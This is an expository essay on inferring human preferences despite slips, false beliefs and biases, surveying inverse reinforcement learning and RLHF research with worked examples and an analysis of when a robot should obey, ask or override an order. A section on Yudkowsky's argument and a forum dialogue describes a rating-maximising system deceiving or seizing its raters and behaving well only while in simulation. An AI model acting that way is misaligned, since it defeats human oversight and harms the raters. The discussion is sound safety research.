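When a soufflé collapses, the learner should lower its estimate of the cook's skill, but not of how much she likes soufflé. Her decision to try one is still evidence of her preferences. She can't have thought her chance of success was above 100%, so, random error aside, a successful soufflé must be worth more to her than the omelette, which is worth 4. A robot whose soufflés always rise can therefore make her one without knowing what she believed about her skill. A robot that often fails also needs to know how much more she values a successful soufflé than the omelette.

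If the owner keeps trying, the learner can infer more, provided she learns from her failures. Suppose she believes in her 60% chance as firmly as if she had already succeeded in six of ten attempts. After 20 actual attempts at her true rate, her count would be 12 successes in 30, so she would put her chances at 40%, and a soufflé would seem no better than an omelette. After 50 actual attempts, her estimate would be 35%. If she is still trying, either a successful soufflé is worth more than 11.4 to her, or she enjoys the attempt, or she is not learning from her failures. Buehler and colleagues' finding that people explain away past delays suggests that the last is a serious possibility.

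A learner should give a confident rating more weight than a hesitant one, but less than the rater's confidence would justify. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, students who gave wider ranges also tended to make larger errors, so their doubts were informative. When those students were 90% sure, they were right roughly 73% of the time. If raters are equally overconfident, a learner that starts with even odds should be 73% sure after one rating made with 90% confidence, and 88% sure after two that agree, assuming that the raters err independently. Taking the two ratings at face value would make it 99% sure.

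The learner can measure how often confident raters are right by including some items with known answers. It has to repeat the measurement as the model changes, because raters who judged the old model's answers well may be much worse at judging the new one's.

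## Telling the kinds of error apart

An owner tells her robot, "Put the blue mug in the dishwasher." The blue mug is hand-painted, and a hot wash would ruin it. She may have made any of the five errors, or none:

- Slip: she meant the green mug.
- False-belief error: she thinks the decoration is a factory print that survives washing.
- Omission: she only wants the table cleared, and does not add that the mug must come out before the machine runs.
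- Acting against one's values: she knows what the wash will do and thinks it would be better to clean the mug by hand, but she can't be bothered tonight.
- Overestimated ability: she knows the paint will come off and wrongly believes that she can repaint it.
- No error: she knows what will happen and doesn't mind, because she has never liked the mug.

The words are the same in all six cases, so the robot needs more evidence. The table lists the expected reaction to each of five things the robot could do. These predictions follow from the definitions of the errors, not from an experiment.

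| Reading | Robot repeats "The blue mug?" | "The wash will strip the paint" | "Are there any exceptions?" | "Will you be glad of this tomorrow?" | She sees the bare mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | "No, the green one" | "I meant the green one" | "No", thinking of the green mug | "Yes", thinking of the green mug | "That's the wrong mug" |
| False belief | "Yes" | Withdraws the request | "No" | "Yes" | Surprised and sorry |
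| Omission | "Yes" | "Take it out before the wash" | "Don't run it with the mug inside" | "Yes" | "You should have taken it out" |
| Against her values | "Yes" | "I know" | "No" | Admits that washing by hand would be better | Sorry but not surprised |
| Overestimated ability | "Yes" | "I'll repaint it" | "No" | "Yes" | Untroubled until the repainting fails |
| No error | "Yes" | "I know" | "No" | "Yes" | Untroubled |

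Repeating her words back to her can expose only a slip, and it doesn't do so reliably, since speakers in Levelt's study missed more than half of the wrong colours they named. Telling her about the paint distinguishes best between the readings of what she said, because only two of them would lead her to give the same reply.

Suppose the robot starts with all six readings equally probable. It repeats the request and she confirms it. If she would notice a slip half the time, the probability of a slip falls from 17% to 9%. The robot then mentions the paint, and she answers, "I know, go ahead." She would certainly say this if she were acting against her values or had made no error. If she planned to repaint the mug and overestimated her ability to do it, she might say this half the time and mention her plan otherwise. Under the other readings, she would reply differently. The probabilities are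 now 40% for acting against her values, 40% for no error and 20% for overestimated ability. She cares about the mug in the first case and not in the second, so the robot still doesn't know whether she wants it kept safe.

Asking her to reflect could distinguish these two, but people sometimes claim a value because it sounds respectable. Her reaction to the bare mug would be better evidence, but getting it would mean ruining the mug. The robot could instead show her a photograph of a similar bare mug. Asking the same question on another evening, as in the consistency tests for raters, would not help if she gives in every evening.

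### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Each reaction in the table is evidence only if one assumes something about people, for example that they answer sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can replace such assumptions. They imagine a learner that can already predict what a person would do in every situation, which would include every reply in the table. Their argument has four steps:

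1. A person's behaviour is the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors.
2. Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour.
3. Preferring simpler pairs does not lead the learner to the right one.
4. The learner therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot get from behaviour.

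Three strange pairs illustrate the second step. All of them fit everything the owner does:

- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She wanted the mug ruined.
- Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function.

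The trick in the second pair works on any explanation, including the right one. If the owner loves the mug and sometimes makes mistakes, a learner can reverse both her reward function and her planner, so that the planner aims for low reward. The two changes cancel out, so her predicted behaviour stays the same.

Opposite goals can also fit the same action without such an odd planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and can call or fold. Bob would beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he does have them. An observer could find out which by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand is weak. She will call if she wants money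 and fold if she wants to flatter him. Telling the owner about the paint is the same kind of test. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting a person this way already requires many assumptions, presumably including that Alice's goal stays the same once she has seen the cards.

For the third step, they measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three strange pairs add very little to that program. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

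### How strong the argument is

The first step is reasonable for mugs, but some people have no settled preference for a planner to act on. The learner is then worse off, because there is no right pair to find.

The second step has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The proof counts every mathematical function as a planner, including many that could not describe a human mind. A critic can reasonably exclude those, but this requires the kind of assumption that a learner needs according to the fourth step.

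The third step is the easiest to challenge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also describe their claim that a realistic pair is more complex than the strange ones as a conjecture.

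The result about reversed goals does not need this conjecture. A program for the right pair needs only a small addition to produce the reversed pair, and the same addition turns the reversed pair back into the right one, so the two programs have similar lengths. Even a small difference could matter, because a learner that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would consider a pair with ten extra bits about a thousand times less likely. The proof does not show which program is shorter, so this learner could become very confident in the wrong pair.

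Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that reward inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree. The argument applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The mug table relies on some of these, such as that people seldom aim for the worst result, and that someone who withdraws a request after learning what it would lead to did not want that outcome. Without the second assumption, we could not rule out that a man who puts down his glass on hearing that it contains petrol had wanted petrol until then.

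But people don't always agree about which choice is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about a puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions therefore help more with slips and simple false beliefs than with someone who knowingly ruins a mug, because observers may disagree about whether she has made an error.

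### Learning people's errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show what can happen when a learner assumes the wrong error. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after working late into the night. The student's error was underestimating the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

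The researchers tested whether a learner could discover a person's errors from data. The learner had to assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone was not enough, because the reversed pair also satisfies it, so they tried adding one of two others. In one version, the learner knew the person's reward function for some tasks. In the other, it assumed that the person was close to rational and began its search from a perfectly rational planner.

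They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people included hyperbolic discounters, people who planned only a few steps ahead and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 also chose their moves with some randomness. A neural network modeled how they planned. The table shows how much of the available reward a robot would collect if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward function.

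| What the learner assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best option | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Errors learned, with reward functions known for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Errors learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Errors learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the errors therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the noisy-rational model, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The learner with neither assumption was better at predicting behaviour. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from a rational planner. Accurate prediction did not mean it had found the right goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

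Shah and colleagues considered the gain small compared with the loss from using a neural network. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained with known rewards recovered 86.9%. But the exact method recovered only 8.7% when that person chose noisily, and averaged 71.9% across all 12. The exact method did better than the network only when its assumptions roughly fitted the person.

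Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, dropped the planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learned to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grid tasks, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

They also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it. The demonstrations only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the network also performed well with demonstrations that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each goal led to a different wrong place, but random errors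 did more harm. A systematic error is harmless to this kind of learner if the learner has learned the pattern and can still tell different goals apart from it.

The method requires many examples with known rewards, and the people it is later used on must behave like those in the examples. One could collect examples of slips and omissions by giving people a goal, such as getting a robot to bring the green mug, and recording what they say. Examples of people acting against their values would be much harder to collect, because people may not care enough about an assigned goal to feel that they are betraying it.

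### When a wrong model still gives the right reward

A learner may not need to identify the error exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two problems in inferring rewards from behaviour. Even a correct model of a person usually leaves several reward functions that fit, and in practice no model of a person is entirely correct. In earlier work, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in the model a learner can afford if it has unlimited data:

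- If it uses the noisy-rational model with the wrong β, it still ranks every way of behaving correctly. This is the only mistake in that model that always preserves the whole ranking.
- If people err in some other pattern but still choose the best action most often in every situation, the noisy-rational model still identifies the best behaviour. It may rank the rest wrongly.
- If it has the wrong discount rate, or a wrong picture of what actions lead to, it may not even identify the best behaviour.
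- If it assumes that people always choose the best action, no departure from that assumption is safe.

In an invented example of the second case, an owner likes the green mug best, then the blue, then the red. She often says "red" when she means "green", so she asks for green 60% of the time, red 25% and blue 15%. A learner with the noisy-rational model correctly puts green first but wrongly puts red above blue, an error that matters only when the green mug is unavailable.

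The condition also helps sort the five errors. Someone who slips only rarely still chooses the best option most often. The man with the petrol bottle, the owner who eats crisps every evening and the overconfident soufflé cook all choose the worse option most of the time, so the noisy-rational model can be wrong even about which option they prefer.

A wrong discount rate matters because some rewards cancel out at one rate but not at another. Suppose that entering the kitchen earns 9 points and leaving it one step later loses 10. For someone who values each later step at 90% of the one before, the visit is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so these rewards do not affect their behaviour. At 80%, the visit is worth 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, so the kitchen becomes attractive. A learner that assumes the wrong rate can infer a liking for kitchens that the person does not have.

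*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in the discount rate, there are reward functions for which the learner's answer is almost unrelated to the truth. Skalse and Abate had at first presumed that a small error would do only slight damage. Small mistakes about behaviour can be just as damaging. With β = 1, someone who prefers blue to green by 0.01 chooses blue 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other.

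These worst cases do not show that a typical inference goes badly wrong. The person in the last example also hardly cares which mug arrives. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions a learner considers might avoid some of the worst cases, as long as the true one is still among them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. If a person is slightly mistaken about the goal, the reward function inferred from their behaviour works about as well in new settings as the person does. This assumes that one reward function, close to the true one, explains what the person does in every setting. The assumption fails for the man with the petrol bottle, who acts as if he likes petrol in a kitchen where the bottles are unlabelled and avoids it in one where they are labelled.

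### What watching cannot settle

Watching someone for longer can help tell the errors apart if one of them wears off. An owner who thought the mugs were dishwasher-safe will probably stop putting them in the dishwasher after ruining one, while an owner who knows better but gives in to laziness may ruin several. Most methods can't use this clue because they assume that people's behaviour follows a fixed pattern, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out.

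Some errors persist however much experience a person gets. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a recipe works 40% of the time and a cook mistakes half of the failures for successes. The cook will think it works 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, and will choose exactly like an unbiased cook whose recipe does work 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell two such users apart better than a coin toss, however many choices are observed.

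An observer that can see the results can tell the kinds of error apart, so a robot in the kitchen should look at the food as well as the cook. Knowing the goal also helps, as it did in Reddy and colleagues' experiments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

Biechy and colleagues also tested an active method on simulated users with confirmation bias, who are more likely to mistake a failure for a success when they expect success. The observer made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it and biased users kept choosing it, which separated the two groups almost completely. The separation took 16 rounds when the observer also forced users to choose that option, and 27 when it waited for them to choose it. The method does not work for every bias, because repeated failures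 do not expose a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure.

Biechy and colleagues had no data from real people. They warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and that systems should never fabricate results. A robot can learn something similar without ruining anything by truthfully telling its owner what the wash will do to her mug, as long as she believes the robot.

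## Treating errors as noise, modelling them or discounting them

A learner that cannot tell which error a person has made still has to decide how much to infer from that person's instruction or rating. It can treat all errors as random noise, model the error and correct for it, or give less weight to feedback that looks mistaken.

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one. The short answer is better by 0.5, but length impresses these raters so much that they judge any long answer as if it were better by 1 than it is. With β = 1, they choose the long answer 62% of the time. The three policies lead to different conclusions:

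- Noise: the learner applies the noisy-rational formula to the 62% and concludes that the long answer is better by 0.5.
- Modelling: the learner knows about the bonus of 1 for length, subtracts it, and concludes that the short answer is better by 0.5.
- Discounting: the learner gives little weight to comparisons between long and short answers and learns mainly from pairs of equal length.

Only modelling recovers the truth from these comparisons, but the learner has to know the size of the bonus. If it estimates the bonus at 0.4, it will still favour the long answer. Discounting requires only a way to recognise suspicious comparisons, but the learner may never find out which of these two answers is better.

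### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues compared noise with modelling by simulating people who had various biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × (r + γV(s′)), summed over the situations s′ that could follow.

P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and r is the immediate reward. V(s′) is the value of being in s′, and the discount factor γ reduces it because it lies in the future. The sum is the value of one action, and the planner takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation.

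| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy-rational |
| Probabilities P | Distorted | Optimistic, pessimistic or under an illusion of control |
| Reward r | Replaced by its logarithm, with extra weight on losses | Averse to losses and insensitive to scale |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replaced by a maximum | Cares about the most intense moment and ignores duration |
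| Discount factor γ | Lowered, made hyperbolic or cut off after a few steps | Short-sighted |

They then generated 20 small random worlds. Each had ten situations with two actions, and each action led at random to one of two situations. Three of the situations gave a reward when the person left them, and each reward could take one of four values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person take 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function.

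The researchers scored the learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that gives the true function a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability scores ln 64, or 4.16. A learner can do worse than that by becoming confident in a wrong answer. If it gives the true function a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9.

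When the learner assumed that biased people were noisy-rational with β = 10, it did worse for some biases than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid that has a large reward far away and a small one nearby. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the large reward, so they walk to the small one. A learner that assumes the person planned the whole route will infer that the distant reward is not much better than the nearby one.

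Even with an imperfect model of a person's bias, the learner could do better than by treating errors as noise. It often did so when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength. It also did so when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon.

### When a biased person reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner had an exact model of a person's bias, it often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one, though they had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With enough data, this held for at least one strength of every bias they tried except the distorted sense of gains and losses.

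Their example of a simulated driver changing lanes among other cars shows why. The learner tries to infer how much the driver's reward depends on speed, and there are four possible reward functions. A driver that plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about the reward. A driver that plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges between the two cars.

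| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally likely reward functions, a learner that saw nothing would give the true one a probability of 25%, so watching the far-sighted driver is almost useless. Watching the most short-sighted driver helps about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

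Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational owner who prefers the green mug always chooses it, whether she prefers it by 1 or by 3. A noisy-rational owner with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time if she prefers it by 1 and 95% of the time if she prefers it by 3, so how often she errs shows how strongly she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while noisy-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

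Providing this information may harm the person, as it does the driver who leaves the road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which might be reasonable in a driving simulator but not in traffic.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody can look up their true reward function to check what the learner inferred. The simulations show how much a learner could gain from an exact model of a person's bias, but the researchers gave the learner that model. In practice, a learner could not get such a model from behaviour alone.

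### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so the case for modelling depends on how much harm small mistakes in the model do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan prove that even a tiny mistake can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

For example, suppose an owner values water 100 units more than petrol, but through slips of the tongue she asks for petrol once in 1,000 times. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1 and makes no allowance for slips would infer that she values water only ln(999), or about 6.9, units more than petrol. Slips in one request out of 1,000 therefore make the inferred difference about 93 units too small. If the true difference were a million, the learner would still infer 6.9.

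This could lead a robot to take a terrible risk. Suppose gin is worth 2 more than water to the owner, and the robot finds a bottle that is 90% likely to contain gin and 10% likely to contain petrol. With the inferred values, pouring from the bottle is better than serving water by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 1.1, but with the true values it is worse by 8.2.

Reassuringly, Hong and colleagues also prove that if the model of the person is strongly log-concave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This condition means that the logarithm of the probability of the person's behaviour, plotted against the rewards the learner might infer, forms a single hill that bends downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The learner chooses the reward at the top. A mistake in the model tilts the hill slightly, which barely moves the top if the hill is sharply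 curved but can move it a long way if the hill is nearly flat.

For a choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of them. At the petrol learner's estimate, the curvature is only about 0.001. If the owner chooses each option at least 10% of the time, the curvature is at least 0.09, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in P shifts the inferred difference by at most about 0.01. A learner can therefore measure a preference more safely from choices that people sometimes make differently than from choices they nearly always make the same way.

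Hong and colleagues checked their theory in simulations and with demonstrations from ten people. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it leaves open whether log-concavity holds in typical cases. They also object to measuring the error as the distance between the true and inferred values. Suppose an owner values the green mug at 0.01 and the blue one at 0. If the learner infers the reverse, the distance is tiny, but the robot will always bring the wrong mug. The robot will bring the right mug if the learner infers 100 for the green one and 0 for the blue, even though the distance is then large.

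Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions differ by comparing how they rank possible ways of behaving. A model tolerates small departures only if reward functions that are very different by this measure always lead to clearly different behaviour. The noisy-rational model fails this condition when preferences are weak. The damaging mistakes about discount rates are also hard to avoid because, as they note, published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably.

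These proofs are compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model is often good enough. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward function, whereas Chan and colleagues measured average results when only 64 were possible. A rough model of a known bias is therefore usually worth having, but it does not justify acting on the inferred reward without checking it. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

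### Giving suspicious ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues tried discounting in RLHF. Their method asks a language model to act as a judge and estimate the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. It then sets β for that rating alone:

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how steeply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating the judge considers 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one it considers 90% likely to be biased gets 0.02. At 0.02, the reward model treats the choice as nearly random and learns almost nothing from it.

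The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose. Many people fall for the Linda problem, but a rater who answers it correctly has given useful feedback. If the method discounted every rating of a question that tends to mislead people, it would discount that rater's answer too.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to reveal 29 biases. From each case they took the right answer and an answer a biased person would give. They made the labels themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the right one. They trained reward models on these labels and used the reward models to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

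The language model answered 42.4% of new questions correctly before this training, 67.6% after training with a varying β, and only about 2% after training with a fixed β. The researchers tried several fixed values, and random ones, with similar results.

The noisy-rational model explains why a fixed β fails. If 75% of the labels favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(3)/β in favour of that answer. Changing β changes the size of the difference but never its direction, and further training then makes the favoured answer more common. The right answer can win only if its single label counts for more than the three opposing labels together, so its β has to be more than three times theirs. The task gets harder as the share of biased labels grows:

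| Biased labels for each right one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results depend heavily on the judge. Compared with a fixed β, the variable β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge was a small model, and for some biases it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse its scores. They also chose k and θ using examples with known answers.

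The experiment therefore shows that discounting can work when the biases are familiar and some right answers are available to check the judge. The labels did not come from real raters, so the experiment does not measure how well the method would work on them. Many things that people rate, such as whether a poem is moving, also have no right answer to check the judge against.

Another difficulty is that the learner trusts a rater mainly when the judge approves of the rater's choice, so the method will suppress an unusual taste if the judge mistakes it for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. Discounting also gives up the information that a correctly modelled bias could provide, as with the short-sighted driver.

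### Auditing the raters' state

The judge has the answers but no information about how tired or upset the rater was. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for errors caused by the raters' state (their mood, attention and self-control while they work). In their model, a share f of ratings comes from raters in an altered state, which raises by δ the probability that they choose a certain kind of answer. Across all ratings, that probability rises by f × δ.

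If 20% of ratings come from such raters and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points. One of two equally good answers then wins 53% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, a language model that used to give the two answers equally often would give the favoured one 77% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured f or δ.

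Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also make the same errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the average of their ratings is about as precise as an average from 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to detect, though no larger. Checking the reward model against other ratings from the same people would not reveal the shift either, because those ratings contain the same error.

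Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlling for changes in topic, model and rating rules, then testing whether raters' choices drift during a session or change for many raters at once. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance and delay advice. A model trained on such ratings should show this pattern when people write about grief or loneliness, but not when they ask factual questions.

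The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each prompt. A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether the raters' state caused any pattern. Testing that would require controlled experiments or companies' records of individual raters, so the influence of raters' state remains a hypothesis.

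If the hypothesis is right, it also creates a problem for Horter and colleagues' method. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a language model used as a judge can pass on preferences it picked up in training. Such a judge might fail to flag the ratings that a learner should discount.

### Raters who are wrong in the same way

Modelling and discounting both leave some systematic errors uncorrected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such errors would be fatal if a powerful enough system learned from them faithfully. His argument runs roughly as follows:

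1. Human raters make systematic errors, which he describes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
2. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes those errors.
3. A system that seeks the highest ratings will favour cases in which the errors raise its score.
4. If a system perfectly maximised the ratings, it would kill the people who give them.

Yudkowsky supports the last step by arguing that a system can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. He adds that nobody knows how to make a system pursue things in the world instead of the signals it receives about them.

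To illustrate the third step, suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest rating because it exploits a common error among raters. A system that picks the best-rated of 10 answers has about a 1% chance of picking such an answer, and one that picks from 10,000 almost certainly will. The risk rises because the system considers more answers, even though the raters are no worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model with RLHF made people approve more of its wrong answers, which is a milder form of the same problem.

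The fourth step is harder to defend. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. His correspondent replies that a slight error would be fine if it were slight everywhere, but in many situations ratings are far from what people want. This can happen even in everyday life. Visitors to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues that make up only 30% of their memories, so a system that improved their remembered happiness could leave them standing in line.

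Tyre then suggests that a huge number of examples might teach a system what happiness is well enough to satisfy people. The correspondent agrees that it would probably learn the concept, but doubts that it would pursue happiness, because pursuing ratings earns more reward whenever the two diverge in training. A system that learned to pursue ratings might later seize the raters and force them to press the approval button.

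Tyre objects that raters would punish any attempt to do this in training. The correspondent argues that this would not be enough. A system that knows it is in a simulation will leave the simulated raters alone, because the real raters outside would mark it down for attacking them. Once it can reach the real raters, the same goal gives it a reason to seize them.

Tyre remains unconvinced because he thinks a system might learn a simple aversion to harming people before it understands the rating process, and that the aversion might last. He also thinks GPT-4 works more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a single goal. The correspondent accepts that some such habits could survive, depending on how AI develops, but expects more general systems to rely more on planning.

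The correspondent also narrows the dispute by separating Yudkowsky's claim, which is about a system that does maximise ratings, from the question of whether training would produce such a system. The claim can be true even if ordinary training on flawed ratings turns out well. Conversely, experiments in which models exploit raters' errors support the third step but do not establish the fourth.

A commenter questions whether strong optimisation must turn even modest errors into disasters. The commenter and Drake Thomas modelled each score as the sum of the true value and an error, and proved that, under certain conditions, selecting ever higher scores also selects ever higher true values. It helps if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors. But the proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true value, which the commenter calls its biggest weakness. Another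 participant replies that a score can track the true value in training and become unrelated to it elsewhere.

The raters who overvalue long answers show how a system could produce errors on purpose. If every extra paragraph added to the score, the system could raise it indefinitely with padding, without improving the answer.

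## Whether to obey, ask or act on the presumed intention

Even a robot that allows for human error has to decide what to do when given an order. If its owner tells it to put her hand-painted mug in the dishwasher, it can obey, ask whether she meant it, or act on what it presumes she wants and wash the mug by hand. Obeying does harm if the order was a mistake. Asking takes up her time and attention even if the order was correct. Acting on a guess overrides her if she meant what she said, and the guess may be wrong even if she didn't.

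### Comparing the costs

Suppose the owner loses 20 points if the paint comes off a mug she wants to keep, 1 point if she has to answer a question, and 5 points if the robot ignores an order she meant. Assume for now that her answer always reveals what she wants and that, if the order was a mistake, she wants the robot to wash the mug by hand. If p is the probability of a mistake, her average loss is 20p points if the robot obeys, 1 if it asks, and 5(1 − p) if it washes the mug by hand without asking.

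| Probability of a mistake | Obey | Ask | Act on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1 | 0.5 |

Obeying does the least expected harm when p is below 5%, asking when it is between 5% and 80%, and acting on the guess when it is above 80%. In general, if a mistake does harm H, a question does harm A and an unwanted override does harm R, asking does the least expected harm when p is between A/H and 1 − A/R.

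The limits depend on the circumstances. If the mug is cheap and losing the paint counts as a loss of only 2, the robot should obey unless a mistake is more than 50% likely. If the mug is an heirloom worth 1,000, the robot should ask once a mistake is more than 0.1% likely. If the owner is asleep and waking her counts as a loss of 10, the robot should never ask, but should obey when a mistake is less than 20% likely and wash the mug by hand when it is more likely than that.

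The robot may be right that the order was a mistake but wrong about what she wanted instead. For example, she may have wanted to keep the mug on the table. If the robot guesses correctly 90% of the time and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 5, acting on the guess is better than asking only when p is above 89%. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time or less, asking is always at least as good.

Asking can also fail. If the robot only repeats "The blue mug?" and the owner notices her mistake half the time, the average loss from asking is 1 + 10p, and asking is the best option only when p is between 10% and 27%. Telling her that the wash will strip the paint should work better. The robot may also be able to load the other dishes first and ask about the mug when the owner comes back into the kitchen, since a question will disturb her less then.

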